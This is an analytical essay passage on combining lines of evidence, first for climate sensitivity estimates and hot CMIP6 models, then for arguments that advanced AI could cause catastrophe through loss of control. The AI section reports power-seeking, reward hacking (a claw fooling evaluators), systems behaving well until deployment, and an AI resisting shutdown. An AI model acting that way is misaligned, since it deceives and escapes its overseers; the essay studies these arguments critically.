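Katzav and Parker doubt that scientists can always understand a complex system by studying simpler ones. They use an example from biology, the field that inspired Held. Scientists can't fully explain a protein's folded shape from the genetic instructions for building it, because other proteins in the cell help it fold. A climate model may likewise behave differently once modellers add feedbacks that simpler models lack. Scientists have to test each time whether a lesson from a simple model still holds in a GCM.

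They also point out that some explanations don't require building up from simple parts. Because energy is conserved, a planet that takes in more heat than it loses must gain energy, whatever its clouds and winds are doing. At some level of detail, a hierarchy will also need parameterisations. These may fail in conditions unlike those in which scientists developed them, so the models that contain them may not have the lasting value Held wanted.

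Katzav and Parker see the three approaches as complementary. A hierarchy can show why models agree, but it doesn't ensure that the GCMs at its most detailed end cover the plausible range of answers, which is the pluralists' main concern. Held makes a similar point, suggesting that the field may need fewer simple models and more GCMs. By contrast, Katzav and Parker propose reducing the number of GCMs towards the effective number of independent models, since the 24 models in CMIP3 carried about as much information as eight independent ones. They suggest using the resources saved for any of the three approaches. They acknowledge that scientists would first have to agree on how to measure independence, and that someone would have to decide which models to abandon.

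## How do models combine with observations and past climates to support the core claims?

Evidence about ECS depends less on having many GCMs than it did a generation ago. Up to its 2001 report, the IPCC based its ECS estimate mainly on the models' values. In its sixth assessment, it excluded those values and relied on observations, past climates and the physics of individual processes. But scientists still use GCMs to interpret all of this evidence, so an error in the models could affect several lines of it at once.

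### Three lines of evidence for one number

A US report put ECS between 1.5 and 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, narrowed it by combining three lines of evidence:

- process understanding, which adds up separate estimates of each feedback, as in the calculation that led to 3.4°C;
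- the warming record since the nineteenth century;
- past climates, mainly the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago.

The warm period shows how a past climate can provide an estimate. The air then held about 375 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 284 before industry, and the planet was about 3°C warmer. The warming effect of the gas depends on the logarithm of its concentration, so the difference amounts to

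ln(375/284) / ln 2 = 0.40

of a doubling. Other greenhouse gases added roughly 40% to this effect, and slow changes in ice sheets and vegetation added roughly another 50%. The total is 0.40 × 1.4 × 1.5, or 0.84 of a doubling, so a full doubling would bring about 3/0.84 = 3.6°C. Sherwood and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in every one of these numbers and found that about 3.2°C fitted best. (Their measure of sensitivity is also about 6% lower than ECS, because it extrapolates from the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide.)

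At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the planet was 3 to 7°C colder than in preindustrial times. A climate sensitivity of about 2.5°C best fits the evidence from this ice age. Scientists know the greenhouse gas levels well because ice cores contain air from that time, but they are unsure how much the ice sheets cooled the planet. For the warm period, the greenhouse gas levels are among the main uncertainties.

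Sherwood and colleagues combined the lines of evidence by calculating how well each possible climate sensitivity fits each one and multiplying the results. A sensitivity of 6°C fits the ice age evidence about 0.35 times as well as the best value does, and the warm period evidence about 0.4 times as well. Neither figure alone rules out 6°C, but their product is only 0.14. Multiplying them is valid only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

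With all the evidence, the sensitivity has a 66% chance of being between 2.6 and 3.9°C. The warming record provides the strongest evidence against lower values, and the ice age provides the strongest evidence against higher ones. The table shows how the estimate changes when a line of evidence is left out. Its last two rows instead assume that, before considering any evidence, every sensitivity up to 20°C is equally likely.

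| Evidence included | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Without process understanding | 2.4–4.1°C | 2.0–5.2°C |
| Without the warming record | 2.3–3.7°C | 2.0–4.6°C |
| Without past climates | 2.6–4.6°C | 2.2–6.4°C |
| All three lines, different starting assumption | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |
| Without process understanding, different starting assumption | 2.8–5.2°C | 2.3–6.9°C |

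The lower end of the range hardly changes with the evidence and starting assumption a scientist accepts, but the upper end changes much more. Sherwood and colleagues therefore also give a wider 66% range of 2.3 to 4.5°C, which covers the alternatives they consider plausible.

### Do the three lines share errors?

Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that might affect more than one line of evidence and examined which way each would push the results. Some errors partly cancel across lines. Industrial particles in the air have hidden some of the recent warming, whereas extra dust in the ice age added to the cooling. A mistake about how strongly particles cool the planet would therefore tend to push the sensitivity estimates from these two periods in opposite directions. Errors that push two lines the same way are more dangerous, because the lines then agree on a wrong answer.

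Sherwood and colleagues also left out evidence that was too similar to what they already had. About 56 million years ago, a huge release of carbon warmed the planet by roughly 5°C. This episode supports a similar climate sensitivity, but researchers reconstruct it from the same kinds of chemical and fossil traces as the later warm period, so the two estimates could share errors. Sherwood's team tested the effect of an 80% correlation between those errors, then decided not to count the episode.

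Modellers could be another link between the models and the temperature record, because they know how much the planet has warmed and may have discarded models or cloud formulas that did not fit. To guard against this, Sherwood and colleagues based their feedback estimates on satellite data and small-scale cloud models as well as GCMs, and estimated the cooling effect of particles from evidence other than the temperature record.

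An unknown process is harder to test for, but Sherwood and colleagues argue that if clouds had a strong, unsuspected effect on warming, it should have shown up in the temperature record or in past climates, unless another surprise happened to cancel it. This is a good reason to want several lines of evidence, though it does not help with an error that affects how scientists interpret all of them.

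### Where the sea warms

The most serious link they found is the pattern effect, in which the strength of the feedbacks depends on where the sea surface warms. When the western tropical Pacific warms most, it heats the air high above the whole tropics. Over the cooler water in the east, that warm air acts as a lid. Moisture collects beneath it and forms low clouds, which reflect sunlight. If the eastern Pacific later warms too, some of these clouds disappear and the planet absorbs more heat.

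In recent decades the western tropical Pacific has warmed and the eastern tropical Pacific mostly has not, a pattern that most GCMs fail to reproduce. If this pattern is temporary, the warming so far makes the planet look less sensitive than it is. Sherwood and colleagues correct for this by lowering their estimate of the heat the planet loses per degree of warming by about 0.5 W/m², from roughly 1.57 to 1.07. With a forcing of 4 W/m² for doubled carbon dioxide, the resulting warming estimated from the historical record rises from 4/1.57 = 2.5°C to 4/1.07 = 3.7°C. The size of the correction comes from experiments with just six GCMs.

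A correction that brings one line of evidence closer to the others needs independent support. Satellites and the physics of low clouds provide it for the effect of sea temperatures on clouds, but there is much less support for the assumption that the pattern of sea warming is temporary. If the pattern is partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide, the GCMs lack a feedback that reduces warming. The correction and the estimate from process understanding would then both be too large, because they assume that the sea will eventually warm fairly evenly.

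Sherwood and colleagues tested this by attributing half of the variance in the correction to an error shared by both lines. By their figures, the errors in the two estimates would then have a correlation of only about 0.18. The 90% range from these two lines alone widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. They concluded that they could treat the three lines as practically independent.

The test may be too weak, since it treats the shared error as equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, although Sherwood and colleagues describe this uncertainty as one-sided. Leaving out one line of evidence prevents double counting, but if process understanding and the warming record share a mistake, whichever line remains still contains it, and only past climates would provide a check. Even so, removing the whole correction would lower the estimate from the warming record to about 2.5°C,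 still far too high to threaten the core claim that carbon dioxide warms the planet.

### The range in the sixth assessment

*The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) is the IPCC chapter behind the feedback calculation. It uses the same three lines of evidence and adds a fourth, emergent constraints, which use observations to choose among the models' results.

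| Line of evidence | Central estimate of ECS | Very likely (at least 90% probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Process understanding | 3.4°C | 2.1–7.7°C |
| Warming record | 2.5–3.5°C | Above 1.8°C |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4°C | Above 1.5°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3°C | 1.5–5.0°C |
| Combined | 3°C | 2–5°C |

The combined likely range for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is 2.5 to 4°C, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The IPCC set the limits by judgement, to the nearest half degree. It has high confidence in the lower limits but only medium confidence in 5°C as the upper limit of the wider "very likely" range. It considers an ECS above 1.5°C virtually certain (a probability of at least 99%).

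It left out the models' own ECS values to avoid counting the models twice, because GCMs already help scientists estimate feedbacks, correct for the pattern effect and turn local evidence about past climates into global temperatures. Forster and colleagues say that the process evidence "builds on and replaces" the models' direct estimates.

The two assessments agree closely, but they are not independent. The IPCC cites Sherwood and colleagues in support of its upper limit, and Piers Forster, Kyle Armour, Thorsten Mauritsen and Masahiro Watanabe worked on both. The agreement is mainly a check on how the evidence was combined, since Sherwood and colleagues calculated probabilities and the IPCC relied more on judgement.

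### Models that warmed too much

The CMIP6 results arrived as scientists were completing this work. Sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C in CMIP5. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* quotes the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather as saying that in about 20% of the new models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes 5°C or more of warming.

Some of these models were improvements by one of the usual standards. Modellers had used satellite observations to correct the mix of ice and liquid water in the models' clouds outside the tropics. As a cloud warms, some of its ice turns into droplets, which reflect more sunlight and so reduce warming. A model whose clouds start with too much ice exaggerates this cooling effect. Correcting the ice can therefore make the clouds more realistic and the model more sensitive. If errors elsewhere had offset the excess ice,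 the improved model may be worse at projecting global temperature.

Other evidence contradicted the models' highest climate sensitivities. The IPCC found that some of the hot models matched recent warming and past climates less well than models whose sensitivity was within its very likely range. It therefore stopped treating every model's projection of global temperature as equally plausible. *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) lists the evidence behind this change as past climates, surface temperatures, ocean heat, and models of physical processes.

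For global temperature, the IPCC first averaged the ranges from published methods that adjust the CMIP6 projections to fit observations. It then combined that average with ranges from an emulator, a very simple, fast climate model that scientists can set to match the assessed ECS. This produced its "very likely" range of 2.4 to 4.8°C for very high emissions. Without the additional evidence, the IPCC would by default have called the models' central 90% range only "likely".

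### Using observations to choose among models

An emergent constraint uses the disagreement among models to estimate ECS. Researchers look for an observable quantity that varies with ECS from model to model. Suppose that models with 0.7°C of warming since the 1970s tend to have an ECS of 3.5°C, and that each 0.1°C less warming goes with 0.5°C less ECS. If the observed warming is 0.6°C, this relationship gives an ECS estimate of 3°C. A study that applied this method to CMIP6 models estimated 2.6°C, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 4.0°C. Others have used the cooling after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, or tropical sea temperatures in the ice age, and got about 2.5°C.

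The relationship has to hold for the real Earth as well as for the models. With a few dozen related models and many quantities to try, researchers will find some relationships by chance. If every model lacks the same process, the relationship may give an estimate far from the true value. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) reports that estimating ECS is by far the most popular use of the method, and that other researchers have heavily scrutinised these results.

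Many constraints based on low tropical clouds gave higher ECS values, around 3.5 to 4°C. The IPCC did not use them for its range because relying on them means assuming that the models represent all other feedbacks without bias. It also chose not to multiply the remaining constraints together as if they were independent, since many of them reuse the same models. When Sherwood and colleagues added emergent constraints to their calculation as a test, both ends of their range rose by only 0.1°C.

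Performance weighting keeps all the models but gives more weight to those that fit observations better. A widely used formula also penalises near-copies:

w = exp[−(D/σ)²] / (1 + Σ exp[−(d/τ)²]).

D is the model's distance from the observations, d is its distance from another model, and Σ sums the terms for all the other models. Researchers choose σ and τ to set how strict the two penalties are. A model with D equal to σ gets 37% of the weight of one that matches the observations perfectly, and a model twice as far away gets less than 2%. Adding an exact duplicate of a model halves that model's weight.

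The choice of σ matters because a small value gives nearly all the weight to a few models. Researchers can check their choice by treating one model as the real world. They weight the other models by how well they match that model's past, then see whether the weighting improves the prediction of its future. But this test cannot detect a process missing from all the models, because the model standing in for the Earth lacks it too.

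### Correction, or protection of an expected answer?

For forty years, scientists had expected an ECS between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and they then gave less weight to many of the models that exceeded that range. Parker warns more generally that scientists may explain away real challenges to their views. The climate has so many possible influences, each of uncertain size, that they can usually find some explanation for an awkward result.

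The comparison with recent warming is also weaker evidence against the hot models than it seems. If the pattern in the Pacific has temporarily held warming down, a model that doesn't reproduce the pattern will warm faster than observed even if its sensitivity is correct. Scientists who use the pattern effect to raise their estimate of ECS should also account for it when they judge the models. The IPCC replies that the problem is smaller for warming over the coming decades, because similar patterns may affect both the recent past and the near future. This is a better argument for weighting near-term projections than for setting a limit on ECS.

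Past climates provide a more independent test, since modellers develop and tune their models mainly on modern data. As a rough calculation, if an ice age 5°C colder than the pre-industrial climate fits a sensitivity of 2.5°C, and cooling is proportional to sensitivity, then a sensitivity of 5°C implies 10°C of cooling. Estimates from fossils and other traces range from 3 to 7°C. A high sensitivity could still be right if the ice sheets and dust had much less effect than scientists think, but that mistake would be separate from any misreading of the Pacific.

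Other signs suggest that this was mostly a correction. Sherwood and colleagues began their project with a workshop in 2015, and they largely followed a strategy for combining evidence that Sherwood, Webb and two others had published in 2016, before the CMIP6 results. The IPCC also raised the bottom of its likely range from 1.5 to 2.5°C, and past climates counted against some of the least sensitive models too. The IPCC still says that the hot models provide insight into unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, and that nobody can yet exclude an ECS above 5°C.

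Scientists still disagree about how other researchers should use these models. In a *Nature* comment, *Climate simulations* (2022), Hausfather and colleagues urged them to follow the IPCC and weight models by how well they reproduce other evidence. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues objected in the same journal, in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (2022). Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains that the IPCC's adjusted ranges are of limited help to people who need daily extremes or regional rainfall. They can compare models at the same level of global warming, such as 2°C, whatever year each model reaches it. This removes most of the effect of how fast a model warms, but not its errors about where rain falls.

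### The growing energy imbalance

The Earth now takes in more energy than it sends back to space, and the difference is growing. The IPCC put it at 0.50 W/m² for 1971–2006 and 0.79 for 2006–2018, and satellites show that it kept growing into the 2020s. If F is the forcing so far, N the imbalance and T the warming, the planet loses

λ = (F − N) / T

for each degree. With a forcing of 2.7 W/m², 1.2°C of warming and an imbalance of 0.8, λ is 1.58, which gives an ECS of about 2.5°C before any correction for the pattern effect. An imbalance of 1.2 gives 3.1°C instead. But if the forcing has also grown by 0.4, for example because cleaner air contains fewer reflective particles, the answer goes back to 2.5°C. Scientists therefore have to find out how much of the extra heat comes from feedbacks and how much from new forcing.

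In 2025, James Hansen and colleagues argued that scientists had underestimated the cooling effect of particles and that ECS is about 4.5°C. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues found that models with a low sensitivity fail to reproduce the satellite trends. Other calculations that year, based on the surface temperature record, gave a sensitivity of about 2.3°C. This dispute affects estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, and therefore how quickly emissions must fall to meet a temperature target. All three results imply that adding carbon dioxide causes substantial warming.

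### Fingerprints of different causes

The claim that people caused the recent warming needs evidence that separates greenhouse gases from other causes. A brighter sun and more carbon dioxide would both warm the surface, but a brighter sun would also warm the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, while more carbon dioxide would cool it. Scientists call such a pattern of change a fingerprint.

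In a simplified example, greenhouse gases warm the surface by 1 unit and cool the stratosphere by 2, and a brighter sun warms both by 1. Observers find 0.9 units of warming at the surface and 1.5 units of cooling above. If g and s are the strengths of the two causes, then

g + s = 0.9 and −2g + s = −1.5.

The solution is g = 0.8 and s = 0.1, so greenhouse gases caused most of the surface warming. With surface data alone, any values of g and s that add up to 0.9 would have fitted.

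Real studies compare patterns across many places and decades. Researchers use models to calculate the pattern each cause would produce, find the combination that best fits the observations, and check whether natural variability could explain what is left over. The method estimates the strength of each cause from observations, so a model that warms too much can still supply a useful pattern. The hot models are therefore less of a problem here than in projections.

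The method separates two influences poorly when their patterns are alike. Greenhouse gases and industrial particles produce partly similar patterns with opposite signs, so a strong greenhouse effect with a lot of particle cooling can look much like a weaker greenhouse effect with less cooling. This helps explain why the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* gives a range of 1.0 to 2.0°C for warming from the main greenhouse gases, but a narrower range of 0.8 to 1.3°C for all human influences together. Its best estimate for the human total, 1.07°C, is about equal to the observed warming.

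The estimate draws on three studies, according to Parker. Two used patterns averaged over many GCMs, and the third relied more on observations. The IPCC took the smallest range that covered all three studies' 90% ranges, then called it only "likely" to allow for possible undetected errors. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt had done a similar calculation with the IPCC's 2013 figures and found a chance of less than 1 in 5,000 that people caused under half of the warming since 1950.

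Researchers can also look for causes without a GCM. Chris Folland and colleagues used statistics to relate monthly global temperatures from 1891 to 2015 to greenhouse gases and particles, the sun, volcanoes and natural swings in the oceans. Three times in that period, warming slowed or stopped for a decade or more, most recently from about 1998 to 2013. The researchers left each slowdown out of the data, fitted their equation to the remaining years, and used it to predict the missing ones, generally with good results. This helps guard against explaining the slowdowns away after the fact, because the equation was not fitted to the years it predicted.

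### Is it the variety that does the work?

In *Computer models and the evidence of anthropogenic climate change*, the philosopher Martin Vezér (2016) applies Staley's distinction between strength and security to these claims. He begins with the evidence that the planet is warming. Thermometers on land and at sea show it, and so do rising seas, shrinking glaciers, declining Arctic ice and spring snow, and moister air. These changes would be very unlikely to occur together if the planet were not warming, so their agreement makes the evidence strong. It also makes the evidence secure, because the other changes would still indicate warming even if the thermometers were faulty.

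Vezér also cites evidence about the cause of the warming: fingerprint studies with models of very different complexity, a warming signal that has spread down into the oceans, and the cooling and contraction of the upper atmosphere. Parker had objected that many weak results might still be only weak evidence. Vezér replies that many independent results would be unlikely to agree on a false claim, even if each model's result is weak by itself. Parker also worried that a single model's result may not be evidence at all. Vezér answers that this depends on the question, and that scientists know enough about the recent past to test their models against it.

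The reply works only to the extent that the results are independent. Most of the models in fingerprint studies are compared with the same temperature record, and scientists use GCMs to estimate how much the climate varies naturally. Joel Katzav objected in 2013 that if the models underestimate natural swings, many attribution studies could be wrong in the same way. On this view, scientists had not yet ruled out that greenhouse gases caused somewhat less than half of the warming since 1950. Katzav accepted that there might be good evidence that people caused some of it.

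More fingerprint studies of the same kind would not answer Katzav's objection. Winsberg's version of the argument from variety is more helpful here, because it focuses on which rival explanation each piece of evidence rules out. For example, laboratory experiments and observations ruled out cosmic rays as a cause of the warming. Agreement among climate models could not have done so, because the models don't usually include any effect of cosmic rays on clouds.

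Ocean measurements provide a similar test of natural swings. A swing that warmed the air by drawing heat from the sea would have cooled the sea. Instead, the oceans gained heat, and they account for 91% of the extra energy the planet has stored since 1971. The ocean data don't exclude every natural explanation, because a swing that reduced cloud cover could warm both sea and air. But fewer clouds would not explain why the upper atmosphere cooled and contracted as the surface warmed.

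## Could different arguments for AI risk support one another in the same way?

Several kinds of evidence together support the claim that people caused the recent warming. People who worry about advanced AI also offer several arguments that reach much the same conclusion, but none of the works discussed below tests these arguments the way philosophers test agreement among climate models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, comes closest. It refers to climate science when discussing how to use several numerical models of AI risk together, but those models describe particular threats and are not general arguments for AI risk.

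### One hypothesis and four arguments for it

Arguments can support one another only if they concern the same claim. Let H be the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe because people lose control of it. "Could" means the chance is too large to ignore, and "catastrophe" means that humanity dies out or permanently loses its say over its own future.

The best-known argument for H is about AI systems that seek power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans to reach objectives and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

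| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
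| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022, and warned that the numbers were unstable. With low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) starts from a common way of training AI, which is to reward a system when people approve of what it does. But people make mistakes, so a system can also earn rewards by fooling them. In one experiment, a system learning to grab a ball with a claw instead put the claw between the ball and the camera, so that the claw appeared to be holding the ball.

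Ngo and colleagues give three ways in which such training could produce an unintended goal. The rewards could be wrong in the same way across many tasks, the system could learn to pursue the reward signal itself, or it could learn a goal that happened to go along with the rewards. For example, a system that needed keys to open boxes learned to collect keys even when it had more than it could use. They think any one of these could be enough to produce such a goal. A capable system with a bad long-term goal might then behave well until people started using it, and seek power afterwards.

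Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues from evolution. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects the most influential AI systems to become selfish, meaning they spread at the expense of people, whether or not they intend to. Less careful developers may outcompete those who build safe systems.

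The last argument does not require any AI system to seek power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work. For more than a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers. If AI did the work more cheaply, people would lose most of that income and the influence that comes with it. A government that got its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, and companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making every AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

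### Why misuse supports a different claim

Someone could also use AI to make a biological weapon. The AI would then be doing what its user wanted, so people would not have lost control of it. Carlsmith leaves such cases out of the 5% estimate, and Kulveit and colleagues also treat misuse as a separate danger.

Evidence can affect the two claims in opposite ways. A method that made AI systems obey their users perfectly would weaken the power-seeking argument, but it could make the systems more useful to terrorists. A strong argument about misuse is therefore a reason to worry about AI, but it is not evidence for H.

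*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) includes both kinds. One of its ten arguments is about people using AI to bring about a future that others would hate, and another is about AI helping to develop dangerous technologies. Seven others are about loss of control or things that could lead to it. These include the arguments that AI will make events move too fast for people to influence, and that nobody understands how current systems work inside. The tenth is based on expert opinion, a different kind of evidence.

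Some accounts combine the two claims. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how many smaller harms from AI could interact and gradually weaken society until it collapses. Misuse could contribute to H in this way by damaging the institutions people need to keep AI under control.

### Five smoke alarms or five fire hazards

If five smoke alarms go off in a house, they are all evidence of the same fire. This kind of agreement makes a result robust. If the alarms are silent but the house has old wiring, a faulty heater, a gas leak, a blocked chimney and a careless smoker, a fire is more likely than in a house with a single hazard, but the gas leak is not evidence that the wiring is bad.

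The arguments for H are mostly like the hazards. Carlsmith and Kulveit describe different ways in which people could lose control. If both are possible, the total risk is higher than if only one is, but showing that one is possible doesn't show that the other is.

Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of catastrophe is 41%. Adding the fifth route raises the total from 34% to 41%, but the other four still have a 10% chance each.

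Now suppose that all five routes require the same premise, which has a 30% chance of being true. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, so if the premise is true, each has a chance of one in three. If nothing else connects the routes, the chance of catastrophe is

0.3 × [1 − (2/3)⁵] = 26%.

| Number of routes, each with a 10% chance | Chance of catastrophe if the routes are independent | If all need a premise with a 30% chance |
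|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 29% |
| No limit | 100% | 30% |

If the routes share a premise, the total risk can't exceed the probability of that premise. Blocking one of the five routes reduces the risk from 41% to 34% if they are independent, but only from 26% to 24% if they share the premise. Making the shared premise false would block all five.

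A shared premise also allows evidence about one route to affect the others. If one route turned out to be certain, the premise would have to be true, and the chance of each other route would rise from 10% to 33%. If the routes were independent, that chance would stay at 10%. These arguments can therefore support one another, but only through the premise they share.

One also has to check that the routes are different before adding them up. Ngo and colleagues mostly explain how systems could come to have the bad objectives that Carlsmith's argument requires, so anyone who gave each argument a 10% chance and added them together would count much of the same danger twice. AI Impacts, the group that published Grace and Young's list, warns that the ten arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. A reader commented on the list that, for the same reason, one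 can't simply multiply the arguments' likelihood ratios together.

### What the arguments share

Like climate models, the arguments can be grouped into families by their shared origins. Ngo and colleagues base their claim about power-seeking on work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) also lies behind Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith describes his report as most similar to an earlier analysis by Ngo, and thanks Ngo for comments. Hendrycks draws mainly on evolutionary biology, and Kulveit and colleagues draw more on economics and political history. The four arguments therefore come from roughly three families, though their authors have read much of the same literature.

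Where the arguments came from matters less than their premises. In the table, "helps" means that a premise strengthens the argument, but some version of the argument would work without it.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Ngo and colleagues | Hendrycks | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at work that brings power or income | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| AI systems plan towards goals | Needed | Needed | Helps | Not needed |
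| Training gives some systems bad goals | Needed | Needed | Helps | Not needed |
| Systems seek power because it serves their goals | Needed | Needed | Helps | Not needed |
| Competition makes people hand over decisions | Helps | Helps | Needed | Needed |
| People and institutions fail to correct the problem in time | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

All four arguments assume very capable AI and weak correction. In Levins's terms, these two premises are the core, and the different accounts of what goes wrong are the parts that vary. Loss of control follows in each account, so the conclusion does not depend on any one of them. For example, someone who thinks developers will learn to give AI systems good goals still has to answer the argument from Kulveit and colleagues.

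The core of the climate case had strong support from outside the models, since physicists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. In the AI case, only the first premise has comparable support. Each time AI systems become more capable, all four arguments get somewhat stronger. If Carlsmith's first premise had a probability of 95% instead of 65%, and the other numbers stayed the same, the product of the probabilities would rise from 5% to 7.5%. But optimists also expect more capable AI, so this progress does little to show whether people will keep control.

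The second premise is harder to measure, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If AI surpasses people at nearly everything and nobody corrects what goes wrong, loss of control follows almost automatically.

### Would each argument have failed if a rival view were true?

On Schupbach's account, a new result adds support if it would have been different if a rival explanation were true. Climate models can meet this condition because a new model's results may differ from the rest, as the hot models' results did. But a list of arguments for AI risk includes only arguments that conclude there is a risk, so their conclusions were certain to match.

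Suppose people who look for a plausible argument for a hypothesis would find one 95% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 90% of the time if it is false. Finding one would then raise an initial confidence of 50% to only about 51%, because the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. A fairer sample of arguments would include every serious attempt to work out what advanced AI will do, including those that found little cause for concern.

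The evidence for a premise can still pass Schupbach's test, even though the list as a whole can't. One rival view is that a system trained on human approval learns to do what people want. If that were always true, the claw would have grabbed the ball, so the experiment counts against the strongest form of this view. It doesn't count against the more moderate view that developers will find and fix such mistakes before they matter.

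Hendrycks's three conditions do less to distinguish harmful AI from helpful AI, because almost any product meets them. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Browsers vary, developers copy successful features, and users abandon worse browsers. Browsers have mostly improved as a result, because users did the selecting. The conditions would therefore hold whether AI evolved to serve people or to exploit them. The argument also depends on the claim that selfish systems will do better than helpful ones, which could be false if customers, courts and regulators reliably punished selfish behaviour.

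Kulveit and colleagues rely on the claim that governments and economies serve people because they need human labour. A rival view is that laws, elections and moral beliefs would be enough to keep them serving people without that need. History is a poor test, because every society so far has depended on human labour, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. States that get most of their income from oil depend less on their citizens' work, so they might provide a partial test, but they also differ from other states in many other ways.

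Climate scientists can also test their ideas on the last ice age. The nearest equivalent for AI is what Grace and Young call the second species argument: people dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so a more capable AI would dominate people. This argument uses evidence that the others mostly don't, but it is weak evidence. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but don't control what happens to them. People also choose how to train AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in human evolution.

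More direct evidence is hard to get safely. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) observes that even indirect empirical tests typically require building powerful AI, which would increase the risk if the risk is real. The paper therefore looks for theoretical models instead, and sets out five conditions that a model must meet to be informative about an argument for extinction.

### Have the reasons changed while the conclusion stayed the same?

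Some critics accept that AI will be important but doubt the published arguments. In the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) mainly criticised a standard story in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other. Its owner gives it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it takes over the world to pursue that goal. Garfinkel doubted that such a jump was likely. He added that in machine learning, developers usually shape a system's behaviour while it becomes more capable, not afterwards. Systems can also learn things nobody can state precisely, such as how to recognise a face, so it wasn't clear to him why human preferences should be so much harder to learn.

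Garfinkel also warned about what he called justification drift. If a community keeps the same conclusion while its reasons change, its members may be looking for reasons to keep believing it. He still supported more work on AI safety, because the field was small and could plausibly help.

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) found that the arguments had changed. *Superintelligence* argued that misaligned goals combined with a sudden jump in capability would probably lead to catastrophe. The argument depended on the jump, because without it people might have time to learn from failures, and no single system could easily take over. Later writers, including Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but kept the concern about goals. Others turned to misuse, war between great powers, or the erosion of human values through competition.

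A similar change in climate modelling counted as good news because projections stayed much the same after modellers repaired known faults. Carlsmith's reply to Adamczewski fits this reading. In Carlsmith's view, the central idea has stayed fairly constant and never depended on the sudden jump. The idea is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were bad, might have reasons to take power from people.

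However, the conclusion has changed somewhat. According to Adamczewski's summary, Christiano and Grace seem undecided about whether the gradual loss of human values counts as an existential risk, and the risks unrelated to misaligned goals are rarely that large. Because the claims became weaker when a premise was dropped, it is less likely that the community was simply defending a fixed conclusion. But the change also means that the later arguments can't all count as further support for the original claim. Unlike a repaired climate model, whose projections are calculated, a person who drops one premise can choose another that restores the conclusion.

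The people who make these arguments also have a lot in common. Carlsmith says the people he discusses AI risk with most are heavily selected for being worried about it, and he expects this to have affected his thinking in ways that are hard to correct. One safeguard is that he received input from Garfinkel, whom he thanks in the report, and he discusses several of Garfinkel's doubts there.

### Does useful power mean dangerous power?

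Philosophers have concentrated on the fourth premise in the table, that systems will seek power because it serves their goals. This premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money, resources and continued existence, help with almost any goal. Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review power-seeking as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk.

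Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the idea into three claims of increasing strength:

- Power would help many agents reach their goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

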